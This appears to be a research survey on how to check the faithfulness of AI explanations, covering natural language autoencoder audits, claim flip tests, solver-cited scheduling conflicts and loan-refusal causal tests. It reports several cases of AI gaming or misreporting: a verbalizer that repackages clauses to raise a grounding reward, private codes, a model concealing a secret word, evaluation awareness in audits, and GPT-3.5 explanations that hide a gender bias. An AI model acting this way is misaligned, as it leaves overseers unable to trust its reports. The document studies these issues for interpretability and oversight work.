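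The last 50 of 550 training rounds included a second reward to reduce false claims. Opus received the text, four sampled continuations of it, and a group of explanations, and scored each explanation from 1 to 9 for overall accuracy. It checked statements about the text against the text, and predictions against the continuations. Specific, correct claims earned the most credit, and vague ones earned almost none. Claims about the model's inner state had no effect on the score because Opus couldn't check them.

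This substantially improved claim accuracy. An earlier version that penalised false claims throughout training also reduced them, but apparently by making the explanations vaguer. For example, one source text describes a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's explanation placed the event at Loyola Chicago and mentioned UC Berkeley. The explanation from the NLA with supervision throughout training described a "likely university setting", which is true only because it no longer names a university.

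A verbalizer can raise its share of accurate claims by leaving out specific ones, without getting any better at describing activations. With accuracy rates of 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details, an explanation with two themes, three entities and five details can go from 33% to 64% accurate by keeping only the themes. Bazzani and Mossing guarded against this by having Opus rate vagueness too, and the short phase of supervision raised that rating only from 3.2 to 3.6. Counting the correct specific claims per explanation would also help, because deleting claims can't increase that number.

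A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, checks explanations without splitting them into claims. It adds to the training reward the share of named items in the explanation, such as names and numbers, that a text search finds in the source. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while reconstruction stayed about the same. The test covers only one model, and the search checks only whether an item appears in the source. If the source mentions Mike, an explanation gets credit for the name "Mike" even if what it says about him is false. Splitting the explanation would produce a separate claim about Mike that could fail a check against the source.

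Lek and colleagues reduced false claims without checking facts during training. The reconstructor in their variant, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation instead of making a single best estimate. An explanation can then earn reward for ruling out some activations even if the average of the remaining ones doesn't change. For Gemma-3-12B, the share of failed claims fell from 77.8% to 60.8% and the share of failed tokens from 44.2% to 33.8%, with little change in how well a reader model could classify the source text from the explanation. For Apertus, the improvement was 8.5 percentage points by claim but only 2.6 by token, so whether the training change looks worthwhile or marginal depends on whether claims or tokens are counted.

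### Absent from the text, present in the activation

All these scores count an unsupported claim as an error. For some claims, that is the wrong conclusion about the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and applied the NLA at the end of the line. The explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. No rabbit had appeared in the text, but Opus went on to write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the activation already held this rhyme, the researchers edited the explanation, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, the word "habit" with "house" and the carrots with cheese. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the activation in Opus. When the added difference was strong enough, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings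 became "mouse" and "house".

The intervention worked only about half the time, and the researchers concede that it may just have made the word "mouse" more likely, but it is still decent evidence that the rabbit was in the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, gives a phrase from the same explanation, "Wearing my white jacket", as an example of an invented detail. The source text supports neither the rabbit nor the jacket, so both claims get the same label, even though the rabbit is probably faithful to the activation and the jacket probably isn't.

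Some of the entity claims in the Korean example may be similar. The NLA's explanation included the claim that a text about Korean historical records referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which it did not. But that is the Korean title of the Joseon dynasty's official annals, so the model's activation on a text about the dynasty's records could well represent it. The claim would then reflect something in the activation despite being false of the text. Nobody has tested whether the activation does represent the Sillok.

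The splitter's wording often determines which of these two versions is checked. Many statements in NLA explanations are noun phrases, such as "Informal, playful poetry collection format", so the splitter has to add a subject to make them readable on their own. The claim fails if the splitter writes "The text is about a rabbit", but if it writes "The model expects a rabbit", Lek and colleagues would leave the claim unassessed, and Bazzani and Mossing would class it as a prediction. Under their training reward, Opus would compare the prediction with the sampled continuations. If the model under study generated those continuations, the comparison is a modest test of faithfulness, because it checks a claim about what the model expects against what the model writes.

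Conversely, a claim can match the text without reflecting the activation, because the verbalizer is a language model and can guess. It could have guessed "rabbit" from an activation that held only "carrot" and "rhyme". If the text had mentioned a rabbit, a labeller would have marked the guess "supported".

Rewarding source support could therefore teach an NLA to leave out true claims about the activation. In a relevant test, Bazzani and Mossing add a concept to the model's activations while it processes an unrelated document, then count how often the explanations mention the concept. The concept is then in the activation but usually not in the text. This was the only evaluation that clearly got worse after they rewarded factual claims. The explanations conveyed other information that the text doesn't state, such as a secret word that the model had learned to conceal, about as well as before,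 so the loss seems limited.

In audits that use NLAs, the important claims are often ones that can't be checked against any text. In one safety test, an explanation contained the thought "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which Claude never wrote in its answer. Anthropic acknowledges that such claims are harder to verify than claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them in bulk by rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. Signs that the model suspected a test became less frequent or stayed level in all 11, although several of the differences were within noise.

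That supports the claims as a group more than any single one. They also counted a transcript as showing suspicion if any of its 50 sampled explanations did. If the grader has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging each explanation, this rule wrongly flags about 5% of transcripts.

A claim that fails against the source text should be labelled "unsupported by the text", not "unfaithful", because the activation may still contain it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) therefore gives each claim two labels, one for whether it is true of the source and one for whether it is grounded in the activation.

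## Changing one claim at a time to see whether the reconstruction depends on it

An NLA's reconstructor lets researchers test a claim without consulting the source text. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto changes one claim in an explanation to a false alternative, leaves the other words unchanged, and has the reconstructor estimate the activation from each version. If the edited version gives a clearly worse estimate, the reconstruction depended on the original claim, and Dingeto calls the claim grounded.

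The measure of quality is the cosine of the angle between the estimate $\hat h$ and the activation $h$, which is 1 if they point the same way. Some similarity arises by chance, so the score subtracts $f$, the average cosine between estimates and activations that don't belong together:

$$r(z) = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - f}{1 - f}.$$

An explanation $z$ scores 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. If $z_{\neg c}$ is the same explanation with only claim $c$ changed, the drop is

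$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c}),$$

and $c$ is grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold $\tau$. For example, if the flip lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.78, the claim is grounded at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.10.

A grounded claim may still be unfaithful, because the test only shows that the reconstructor relies on the claim, and the model under study may not use that information. In one of Dingeto's small models, certain content was easy to read from the activation, yet altering the activation barely changed the model's behaviour.

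### Four labels in a story with known contents

A claim can be grounded or ungrounded, and true or false, which gives four labels. To assign them without a judge, Dingeto trained small models on stories generated from a template. Each story gives a character's name, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. The recorded activation comes from a point before the activity, so it can't contain the activity or the ending.

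The table shows two NLAs' explanations of the same story. The first NLA had ordinary training. The second explains a model that Dingeto also trained to keep the details it read easy to recover from its activations.

| Detail | In the story | First explanation | Drop | Second explanation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | Mia | 0.33 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | forest | 0.32 |
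| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | compass | 0.33 |
| Activity (later) | juggle | paint | 0.14 | juggle | 0.00 |
| Ending (later) | bead | shell | 0.00 | acorn | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 0.05, "forest" is grounded and true. "Mia" in the first explanation is true but ungrounded, and "shell" is false and ungrounded. "Market", "mirror" and "paint" are false because the story contains none of them, but they are grounded because replacing any of them makes the reconstruction worse. The first explanation still scored 0.94 overall.

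The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so training can produce a convention in which "market" conveys something about the activation other than a market. Dingeto calls this a private code and found one in all five runs with ordinary training. As a check, Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had not been trained on that verbalizer's explanations. For the details that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. Anyone who used only the original reconstructor and treated grounded claims as faithful would have accepted the false claims.

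Larger NLAs show less sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations from their Claude NLAs, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. That makes codes based on exact wording unlikely. It is weaker evidence against codes like "market", because the French translation would use "marché" and the reconstructor might treat it the same way.

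### Few specific claims are grounded in a real NLA

Dingeto then applied the flip test to a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picked out 1,517 salient, specific claims from explanations of ordinary web text. The explanations reconstructed their activations well, with a score of 0.84, but only 4.2% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02. The share fell to 2.1% at 0.05 and to 1.6%, or roughly 24 claims, at 0.10. Random variation can't account for many of these, since 95% of the flips that carried no signal changed the score by less than 0.017.

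These percentages are lower bounds, because the test misses much true grounding. In a related check, Dingeto tested for a topic known to be in the activation and recovered it only 28% of the time. If flips missed specific claims at the same rate, the 2.1% would become 7.5%. This correction is rough, because the check used a different procedure and tested topics rather than specific claims, but the low recovery rate shows that "ungrounded" is weak evidence against any single claim.

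The test accounts for only part of the low figures, though. Dingeto also trained linear probes, simple decoders that read information directly from activations. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18% of the time, so many of the details were probably not easily readable from the activations.

Reconstruction relies mostly on the general subject. A paraphrase kept 89% of the original score, while masking all the content words left only 4%. The 2% is the grounded share of specific claims only, because the audit didn't cover the rest of the explanation. A splitter that also listed themes would probably give a higher grounded share.

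### True accounts against rivals with false claims

Kevin Denamganaï's October 2026 draft, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a different comparison. The reconstructor estimated an activation from each of two competing accounts, and the account that gave the estimate closer to the real activation was chosen. The accounts counted as true were explanations that a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA wrote for activations from 40 chatbot conversations.

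The true account won all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. The harder comparisons were with copies of the true account in which another language model had falsified one, two or four claims, leaving at least 96% of the words unchanged. The true account won 56% to 64% of these, where guessing would give 50%. With a single false claim it won 60.2%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%, so that result could be chance. When the copies instead had mechanical word swaps that weren't designed to falsify anything, the true account won 48% to 51%, so there may be a weak preference for the truth.

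One rival changed "trademark" to "copyright" in an explanation of a conversation about trademark compliance. The other eight claims stayed the same. Changes this small move the estimate, but they hardly affect its accuracy. Replacing one word moved it by 1.6 degrees on average, at almost a right angle to an existing error of 22 degrees. Treating the angles as lengths in a right triangle gives a new error of

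$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees},$$

and Denamganaï measured the same increase, 0.06 degrees, for rivals with one false claim. An ungrounded claim can therefore influence the reconstruction. It just doesn't bring the reconstruction noticeably closer to the activation than a false alternative would.

An increase from 22 to 22.06 degrees lowers the cosine by about 0.0004. The smallest threshold in Dingeto's audit was 0.02. The two scores aren't on quite the same scale, because Dingeto centres the activations before comparing them, but the gap between 0.0004 and 0.02 is large enough to help explain why so few claims passed.

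The rival comparison could make the reconstructor look worse than it is, because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true. In one of Dingeto's tests, about 75% of the claims in randomly chosen explanations were false. If the claim changed in the rival was already false, both accounts are wrong on that point, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor either.

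If only a quarter of the claims had been true before they were changed, and the reconstructor was at chance on the rest, it would have needed to score 91% on the true ones to reach 0.602 overall. Checking each claim against the conversation before falsifying it would show how much this matters. The study would also need more data, since the result for one false claim comes from one position in each of 35 conversations.

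### The edit has to change one claim and nothing else

The flip test depends on the person or program that writes the false alternatives. Dingeto compared two language models in this role. One changed a single claim and nothing else in 68.4% of its edits, and the other did so in 99.3%. Most of the bad edits also rewrote words next to the claim. These oversized edits inflated the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold. Dingeto withdrew several earlier results after finding that oversized edits had contaminated about a third of the labels behind them.

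Denamganaï's measurements suggest why the inflation was so severe. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the reconstruction error by 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much as falsifying one claim did. If an edit falsifies a date and also rewords the rest of its sentence, most of the added error may come from the rewording.

Edits can also be too small. A language-model judge confirmed that the meaning had changed in only 48% of the rivals that were supposed to contain one false claim. Some edits swapped a word for a near-synonym, such as "advantages" for "benefits". Such an edit leaves the claim true, so the score barely changes and the original claim wrongly looks ungrounded. Denamganaï therefore used only the confirmed rivals in the main results.

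An edit can test a single claim only if the splitter has produced a claim that can be changed alone. In the invented explanation of Korean court records, replacing "Busan" with "Incheon" changes one detail. The claim that a text mentions "a Korean historical figure named Jungjong" is harder to edit. If the splitter lists the nationality and the name separately, changing "Korean" to "French" leaves a French figure with a Korean king's name. Changing the name as well fixes the mismatch but alters two claims. The nationality and the name should therefore be one unit for this test, even though FActScore's prompt would tend to separate them.

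An explanation has been split too finely if nobody can make one claim false without also changing a neighbouring claim. A claim that covers an entire theme is too broad because it can be false in many ways. If changing it causes a large drop in reconstruction quality, the drop doesn't show which part of the claim the reconstruction depended on.

The size of the units also directly affects the share of grounded claims. Suppose that changing "Korean" or "royal records" alone lowers the score by 0.03, and changing both lowers it by 0.06. At a threshold of 0.05, a splitter that keeps them together gets one grounded claim out of one, while a splitter that separates them gets none out of two. Because the same threshold means different things for different splitters, a report of the grounded share should include the typical number of words each flip changed.

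Dingeto also tried masking the words of a claim with neutral filler and measuring how much the reconstruction worsened. The results agreed almost perfectly with those of the flip test when the edits were clean (an AUC of 0.997, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0.5 means chance). Masking needs no false alternatives, which can be badly written, but someone still has to decide which words belong to the claim.

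### Deleting claims instead of changing them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier deleted individual claims from explanations by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 and measured how much the reconstruction error changed. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, those related to the source text mattered more than unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

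Deleting a claim can give a different result from replacing it with a false alternative. The NLA wrongly stated that a text about Korean records referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Deleting that title also removes a hint that the text is about Korean history, so the reconstruction may suffer. Replacing it with the title of another Korean chronicle keeps the hint, and the reconstruction score may hardly change. Replacing it with the title of a French chronicle would remove the hint and add a misleading one. So even if the claim is perfectly isolated, the result depends on which false alternative the editor chooses.

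Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld question whether the deletion results have anything to do with truth. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, they argue that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the source text, and that true claims do better because they are usually the closest. They reason that if it rewarded truth, a related false claim should do no better than an unrelated false one. This is a fair reading, but a related false claim may contain some truth that the splitter didn't separate. For example, "A Korean king named Sejong" is partly right about a text that mentions a different Korean king.

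Specificity could also explain part of the difference. Claims about themes are true more often than claims about details, so deleting a true claim would often mean deleting a theme. Dingeto's masking results suggest that reconstruction depends mostly on the general subject. Comparing true and false claims of similar length and specificity would separate these explanations.

The deletion experiment covered only claims about the input text. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without much effect on the score. That claim matters more to someone auditing the model, and checking it would require changing the activation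 and watching what the model does.

### When two claims repeat the same content

Dingeto flips claims one at a time, which can hide the importance of anything the explanation mentions twice. If the text names Korea in two places, the reconstructor can still get Korea from one mention after the editor changes the other. Each flip then causes only a small drop, and both claims look ungrounded.

In an invented example, an explanation makes the same claim twice and scores 0.84. Flipping either mention alone lowers the score to 0.83, and flipping both lowers it to 0.74. At a threshold of 0.05, neither mention is grounded by itself, but the repeated claim is, because the joint drop is 0.10. The result is one grounded claim out of one if the splitter removes duplicates and the editor changes every mention together, but none out of two if the splitter lists both mentions.

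Repetition of this kind is common in NLA explanations. The explanation describing an expected rhyme with "rabbit" mentions rabbits 13 times across its five paragraphs. To steer Claude towards "mouse", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every mention. They didn't report the effect of changing just one, but that would be a poor test of whether the reconstruction depended on the rabbit, because the other 12 mentions would remain.

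Leftover mentions can also exaggerate a dependence. Changing one mention but not the others makes the explanation contradict itself, and the reconstructor may respond to the contradiction rather than to the loss of the claim. Repetition does not always hide a dependence, either. Both story explanations name Mia twice, but flipping her name lowered the score by 0.01 in the first and by 0.33 in the second.

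Overlap is harder to handle than exact repetition. In the Korean example, "Sejong", "Busan" and "Admiral Yi" all suggest Korea without naming it, so flipping only the word "Korean" might barely change the reconstruction, even if the claim that the officials were Korean is grounded. Themes that an explanation supports with many details would then be the most likely to look ungrounded. If repetition within one explanation is a sign of truth, as it is across the explanations of neighbouring words, single flips would underrate some of the most reliable content.

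A better procedure is to flip all the claims that share content together, and to keep the results of single flips separate. Testing every pair would take 190 extra flips for an explanation with 20 claims, and would still miss content that appears three times. Grouping requires judgement about which claims overlap. A large group also needs a large edit, so the resulting drop in reconstruction quality isn't comparable with the drop from changing a single word. Masking an unrelated passage of the same length would give a fairer baseline.

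### What happened when the verbalizer earned rewards for grounded clauses

Since so few claims were grounded, Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounding. Extending the usual training isn't a reliable alternative, because Bazzani and Mossing found that it can lower an NLA's performance on some auditing tests.

The reward scored each explanation clause by clause. Dingeto tried training the verbalizer on the best of its own samples, and also tried reinforcement learning. The reward rose with both methods, but a separate audit of individual claims found no real change. At a threshold of 0.05, 2.1% of the claims were grounded before either method, 2.5% after the first and 2.0% after reinforcement learning. The last two figures are within the original NLA's 95% interval of 1.5% to 2.9%.

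Statistics on the explanations suggest that this happened because the verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences. This changed the units that the reward counted but did not ground more of the claims.

Suppose an explanation has eight clauses, each with one claim, and only two of the claims are grounded. The clause score is 2 out of 8, or 25%. If the verbalizer attaches the six ungrounded claims to the two clauses with grounded ones, every clause contains something the reconstruction depends on, and the score becomes 2 out of 2, or 100%, even though the explanation makes the same eight claims. Merging can also let several weak claims pass the threshold together, as with "Korean" and "royal records".

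The same problem affects any label whose units the explainer controls, including labels for faithfulness. Suppose a bank trains a model to keep down the share of unfaithful sentences in its refusal letters. If a letter gives five reasons in five separate sentences and three are unfaithful, the share is 60%. If the model puts the three false reasons into one sentence, the share falls to a third, but the applicant receives the same false information. The model could lower the share further by spreading its true reasons over more sentences.

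The minimum rule removes this incentive because a letter with even one false sentence fails, however the model arranges it. But the model could then pass by giving fewer reasons.

Splitting the explanation after the model has written it, with a splitter whose units don't follow the model's punctuation, is safer. Dingeto noticed the repackaging because the audit used different units from the reward. Developers who train on claim labels could likewise keep a second splitter out of training and check whether its labels improve too. Dingeto didn't reward the verbalizer on the audit's units, so the experiment doesn't show whether a verbalizer could also learn to game a claim splitter. It might, for instance, write its true claims as lists, which splitters tend to split into many units, and its false ones as long phrases, which they tend to leave whole.

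## Reasons that count only together: explanations checked by a solver

Flipping one claim at a time can mislead when an NLA explanation makes the same point twice, because the remaining mention keeps the reconstruction intact. Reasons for a decision can hide each other's effects in the same way. If a bank's model would reject an applicant for her debts alone, raising her income changes nothing, even if the model also rejects applicants for low income. It is hard to tell whether a neural network has such a second reason. A scheduling program has explicit rules, so a solver can compute exactly what would happen without any one of them.

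Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, uses a solver this way to explain why a scheduler rejected requests for satellite images.

### What the solver cites

Each request (also called an order) needs an imaging pass, which is a period when a satellite can see the target. The satellite must have room to store the image, and it needs a later downlink pass to send the data to a ground station. It can't use two passes that overlap or that leave too little time to turn between them. The solver looks for the most valuable schedule that satisfies these constraints.

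To explain a rejection, Khan adds the constraint that the schedule must include the order, and the solver checks whether any schedule is still possible. If one is, the order lost out to more valuable ones. If none is, the explanation cites a minimal infeasible subset, which is a set of constraints that can't all hold together although any smaller selection of them can. A simple algorithm finds it:

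1. Start with all the constraints, including the forced order.
2. Remove one constraint and have the solver check whether a schedule now exists.
3. If none exists, discard the constraint for good. If one exists, put the constraint back.
4. Repeat until every constraint has had its turn.

The remaining constraints become a sentence for the operator, for example that an order needs a certain pass, but this pass clashes with one that serves another order. This text doesn't need to be split into claims, because each constraint it cites is already a single claim.

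Khan requires the citation to pass two checks. The cited constraints must together rule out the order, which catches missing reasons. Each must also be necessary, which catches superfluous ones.

### Removing a constraint from the list or from the whole problem

Khan describes the individual check in two ways that don't always agree. One passage says that the whole problem, with the order still forced in, must become feasible when any one cited constraint is removed. The algorithm instead removes constraints from a list that has already shrunk. If $M$ is the whole problem and $I$ the cited set, it therefore guarantees that $I \setminus \{c\}$ is feasible for every cited constraint $c$, but not that $M \setminus \{c\}$ is.

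The difference matters when two separate conflicts block the same order. Suppose there is too little storage for the image, and a policy also forbids photographing the target. If the algorithm tries removing the storage limit first, the policy still blocks the order, so the algorithm discards the storage limit. It then keeps the policy, because nothing else remaining on the list blocks the order. If it had tried removing the policy first, it would have kept only the storage limit. Either explanation passes both checks on the cited set, but neither constraint passes the individual check on the whole problem, because the other one still blocks the order.

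This follows from general results about conflicting constraints. The definitions in *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) imply that removing a single constraint can repair the problem only if that constraint belongs to every conflict. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) states that larger repairs must remove at least one constraint from each minimal conflict. So a minimal infeasible subset establishes that its constraints are enough to block the order, but not that fixing them will get the order scheduled.

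### Seven impossible orders

Khan tested the method on ten orders for three radar satellites, with one ground station on Svalbard. Two of the satellites never come within reach of the station, and the third has four downlink passes. Each satellite has 1.6 GB of free storage, but an image takes 1.8 GB. The solver scheduled one order, passed over two for more valuable orders, and found the other seven impossible.

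The explanations for these seven orders cited 15 constraints, and all 15 passed the checks. The algorithm guarantees this result, so it mostly confirms that the program works as designed. A more informative test was to fix what each explanation cited, by adding storage or a downlink pass, and solve the full problem again. All seven orders could then be scheduled. If a separate conflict had remained after a fix, that order would still have been impossible to schedule, so the weaker guarantee did no harm here.

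The explanations were also identical across eight random seeds for the solver. But the order in which the algorithm tries the constraints determines which of two separate conflicts it finds, and changing the seed is not the same as changing that order.

For comparison, Khan wrote a second explainer that inspects the finished schedule without using the solver. It considers each possible imaging pass separately and reports the obstacles to the pass that has the fewest. It gave nine reasons for the seven orders. Two were superfluous because each cited a missing downlink for an order that the storage limit alone would have blocked.

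For three other orders, the second explainer found only half of the reason. Either type of satellite could have taken these images, but one type had no downlink and the other had too little storage. The orders were impossible only because both obstacles applied. The explainer cited the missing downlink but not the lack of storage.

Its error rate depends on the unit counted. Two of nine reasons were wrong (22%), as were two of seven explanations (29%). Five of the seven explanations (71%) would mislead readers who took each list of reasons to be complete. Khan designed the test to produce conflicts of this kind, so these figures don't measure how common such errors are in practice.

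Khan warns that an incomplete explanation leads operators to make corrections that have no effect, but that wouldn't happen with these three orders. By Khan's account, removing either obstacle makes the order schedulable, so an operator who arranged a downlink would succeed and would only miss the chance to add storage instead. A correction would have no effect if each obstacle were enough to block the order by itself, but then Khan's method would also give an incomplete explanation, because it reports only one conflict.

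### The loan explanation under two rules

So far, the model in the loan example has used only debts. Now suppose the same applicant, with her low income and high debts, gets the same letter from a model that also uses income. One such model rejects people only if they have both a low income and high debts. Another rejects anyone who has either.

Three tests are available:

- The removal test changes one fact and keeps the other. If raising her income gets her approved, "her low income contributed" passes.
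- The alone-is-enough test starts from an applicant with a good income and low debts, and introduces one problem. If a low income by itself leads to rejection, the claim passes.
- The pair test changes both facts together. If she is then approved, the claim that the two together led to the rejection passes.

| The model rejects if | Income, removal | Income, alone | Debts, removal | Debts, alone | Pair |
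|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income is low and debts are high | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| Income is low or debts are high | Unfaithful | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| Debts are high | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful |

When either problem alone is enough for the model's decision, the removal test labels both reasons unfaithful, even though the model counts both as problems. Including the claim about age, 2 of the letter's 3 claims would be labeled unfaithful. If the splitter had kept income and debts together as one reason, the count would be 0 of 2. The alone-is-enough test wrongly labels both reasons unfaithful when the model's decision depends on having both problems together.

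The same error can occur with claims that a factor played no part. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has high debts or is over 70, and the applicant is 75 with high debts. Changing only her age doesn't get her approved, so the claim "Her age played no part" passes the removal test, even though the model would have rejected her for her age alone. The alone-is-enough test catches this case, so anyone checking explanations for concealed discrimination should add it.

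### Overdetermination and actual causes

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. The removal test, known in law as the "but-for" test, fails in these cases. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If either one alone would have burned the forest down, the fire would have happened without the other, so neither passes the but-for test. Under Halpern's modified definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. Under earlier versions, each is a cause by itself, because we can test whether the lightning mattered by supposing that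 the arsonist never dropped the match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause under all the versions.

Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right. For labelling explanations, the choice matters less than it might seem. "Her low income contributed to the rejection" is a modest claim, and it should count as faithful if her income was part of a cause. A claim that her income *decided* the outcome would need more than that.

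A label can also be a score from 0 to 1. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) applies a measure of responsibility to the forest fire. In simple cases like this one, a cause's score is 1 divided by the number of things that must change together to prevent the outcome. The lightning and the match each score 1 if the fire needed both, and 1/2 if either was enough. Likewise, low income scores 1 under the first loan rule, 1/2 under the second and 0 if the model uses only debts, whereas the removal test gives the same result in the last two cases.

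A cause is also not always an adequate explanation. According to *Causes and Explanations*, if a fire needs two arsonists, each is a cause, but normally neither alone explains the fire. If one arsonist is enough, either one explains it. Likewise, a refusal letter that mentioned only income would be adequate under the "either" rule but incomplete under the "both" rule, even though the claim about income is true either way.

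### When both single tests fail

Accepting a reason that passes either test would work for the three loan models in the table, but not in general. Suppose a model rejects anyone with at least two of three problems: low income, high debts and missed payments. The applicant has all three. Fixing one leaves two, so the model still rejects her, and no problem is enough by itself to cause a rejection. Both tests therefore label all three reasons unfaithful, even though fixing any two of the problems would get her approved.

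*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) uses a rule of this form as an example. In the paper, a feature is "necessary" if it belongs to every minimal set of input features that guarantees the model's output, and "relevant" if it belongs to at least one. In the example, three features are relevant and none is necessary. Saying that a feature "contributed" is closer to saying that it is relevant, but changing one feature at a time tests only whether each is necessary.

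Testing whether a feature is relevant can be much harder than testing whether it is necessary. For monotonic classifiers, where raising an input never lowers the output, Huang and colleagues show that one efficient check determines whether a feature is necessary. Deciding whether it is relevant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking every group of reasons is still manageable for a short letter, since five reasons form only 31 groups, but twenty form more than a million.

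Testing every group of stated reasons can still miss a reason that the letter leaves out. If the model would also have rejected the applicant for her postcode, changing her income and debts together wouldn't get her approved, so even the pair would fail the test. The alone-is-enough test would still work, as long as the starting applicant has an acceptable postcode.

Researchers who study the components inside neural networks have the same problem. They can disrupt one component of a working model, or restore one component in a run where the others are disrupted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that when an output needs two components together, disrupting each one in turn identifies both, and when either component is enough, restoring each one in turn identifies both. Backup components in language models can create the second situation. *Navigating by Old Maps*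 (2026) therefore combines the two methods.

Written reasoning can also contain several independent routes to the same answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes single steps from a model's chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes. The paper acknowledges that when a model has several such routes, its steps would appear decorative even if it had used all of them, because removing any one step would leave the answer unchanged.

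### When to keep a compound reason whole

A compound reason should stay whole if the explanation presents the combination as the reason, as in "her income was too low for debts of that size". Splitting this into a claim about income and a claim about debts would change its meaning. A compound reason should also be scored as a whole if it passes a test that its parts fail separately, because labelling each part unfaithful would report errors that the explanation doesn't contain.

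The group must not include anything superfluous. Halpern's definition has a condition that rules this out. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. Labellers need the same condition. In the debts-only model, the pair passes only because changing the debts is enough, so low income wrongly gets a "faithful" label. The same error could occur when people labelled compound summary sentences as a whole. Labellers should therefore test the smaller groups before accepting a larger one.

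Some facts belong together because a single action would change them all. A satellite that has too little room for an image at one pass will usually still have too little at the next, unless it sends data down in between. Several storage limits then block the order, and removing just one of them does not unblock it. Khan tags the constraints by category, so an explanation can report these limits as one storage conflict, and an operator can relax them all by adding storage.

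Keeping a reason whole can lose information even when the grouping is right. "Low income and high debts together led to the rejection" passes the pair test under both of the new loan rules, but the applicant's options differ. If the model rejects only when both problems are present, she can get approved by fixing whichever is easier. If either problem is enough for a rejection, she has to fix both. The label on the pair should therefore include a note, either "only together" or "either was enough". The removal and alone-is-enough tests can show which note is correct.

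## Explanations of a model's answers, labelled concept by concept

A loan model has a fixed list of inputs to change in a test, but a question put to a chatbot is a passage of text, so someone has to decide which parts of it to change together. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) divide the question into concepts, which are pieces of information that an editor can change while leaving the rest of the question alone, such as the candidates' ages in a question about hiring. They do not use the sentences of the explanation to choose the concepts.

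In Matton and colleagues' opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man (A) and a 26-year-old woman (B), each with two good qualities. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills 85% of the time and age 62%, but never gender. The researchers then swapped only the candidates' genders. The model chose the woman, now candidate A, 70% of the time, and its explanations again never mentioned gender.

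Candidate A won 48% of the time, averaged over the two versions, so the ages and qualities that the explanations cited gave neither candidate much of an advantage overall, though their effects may have cancelled out. Splitting these explanations more finely wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of them contains a claim about gender.

### From a question to a faithfulness score

The full method has five steps:

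1. A second language model, here GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, with their current values and plausible alternatives. It also sorts them into categories such as behaviour and identity.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question once for each change. Some edits remove a concept, and others replace its value, usually by swapping the details of two people.
3. The model under study answers the original and every edited version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
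4. GPT-4o reads the explanations of the original question and judges which concepts they imply were influential.
5. The researchers compare these judgements with the measured effects.

For a concept $C$ in a question $x$, with a set $V$ of alternative values, the causal effect is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{C \to v}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

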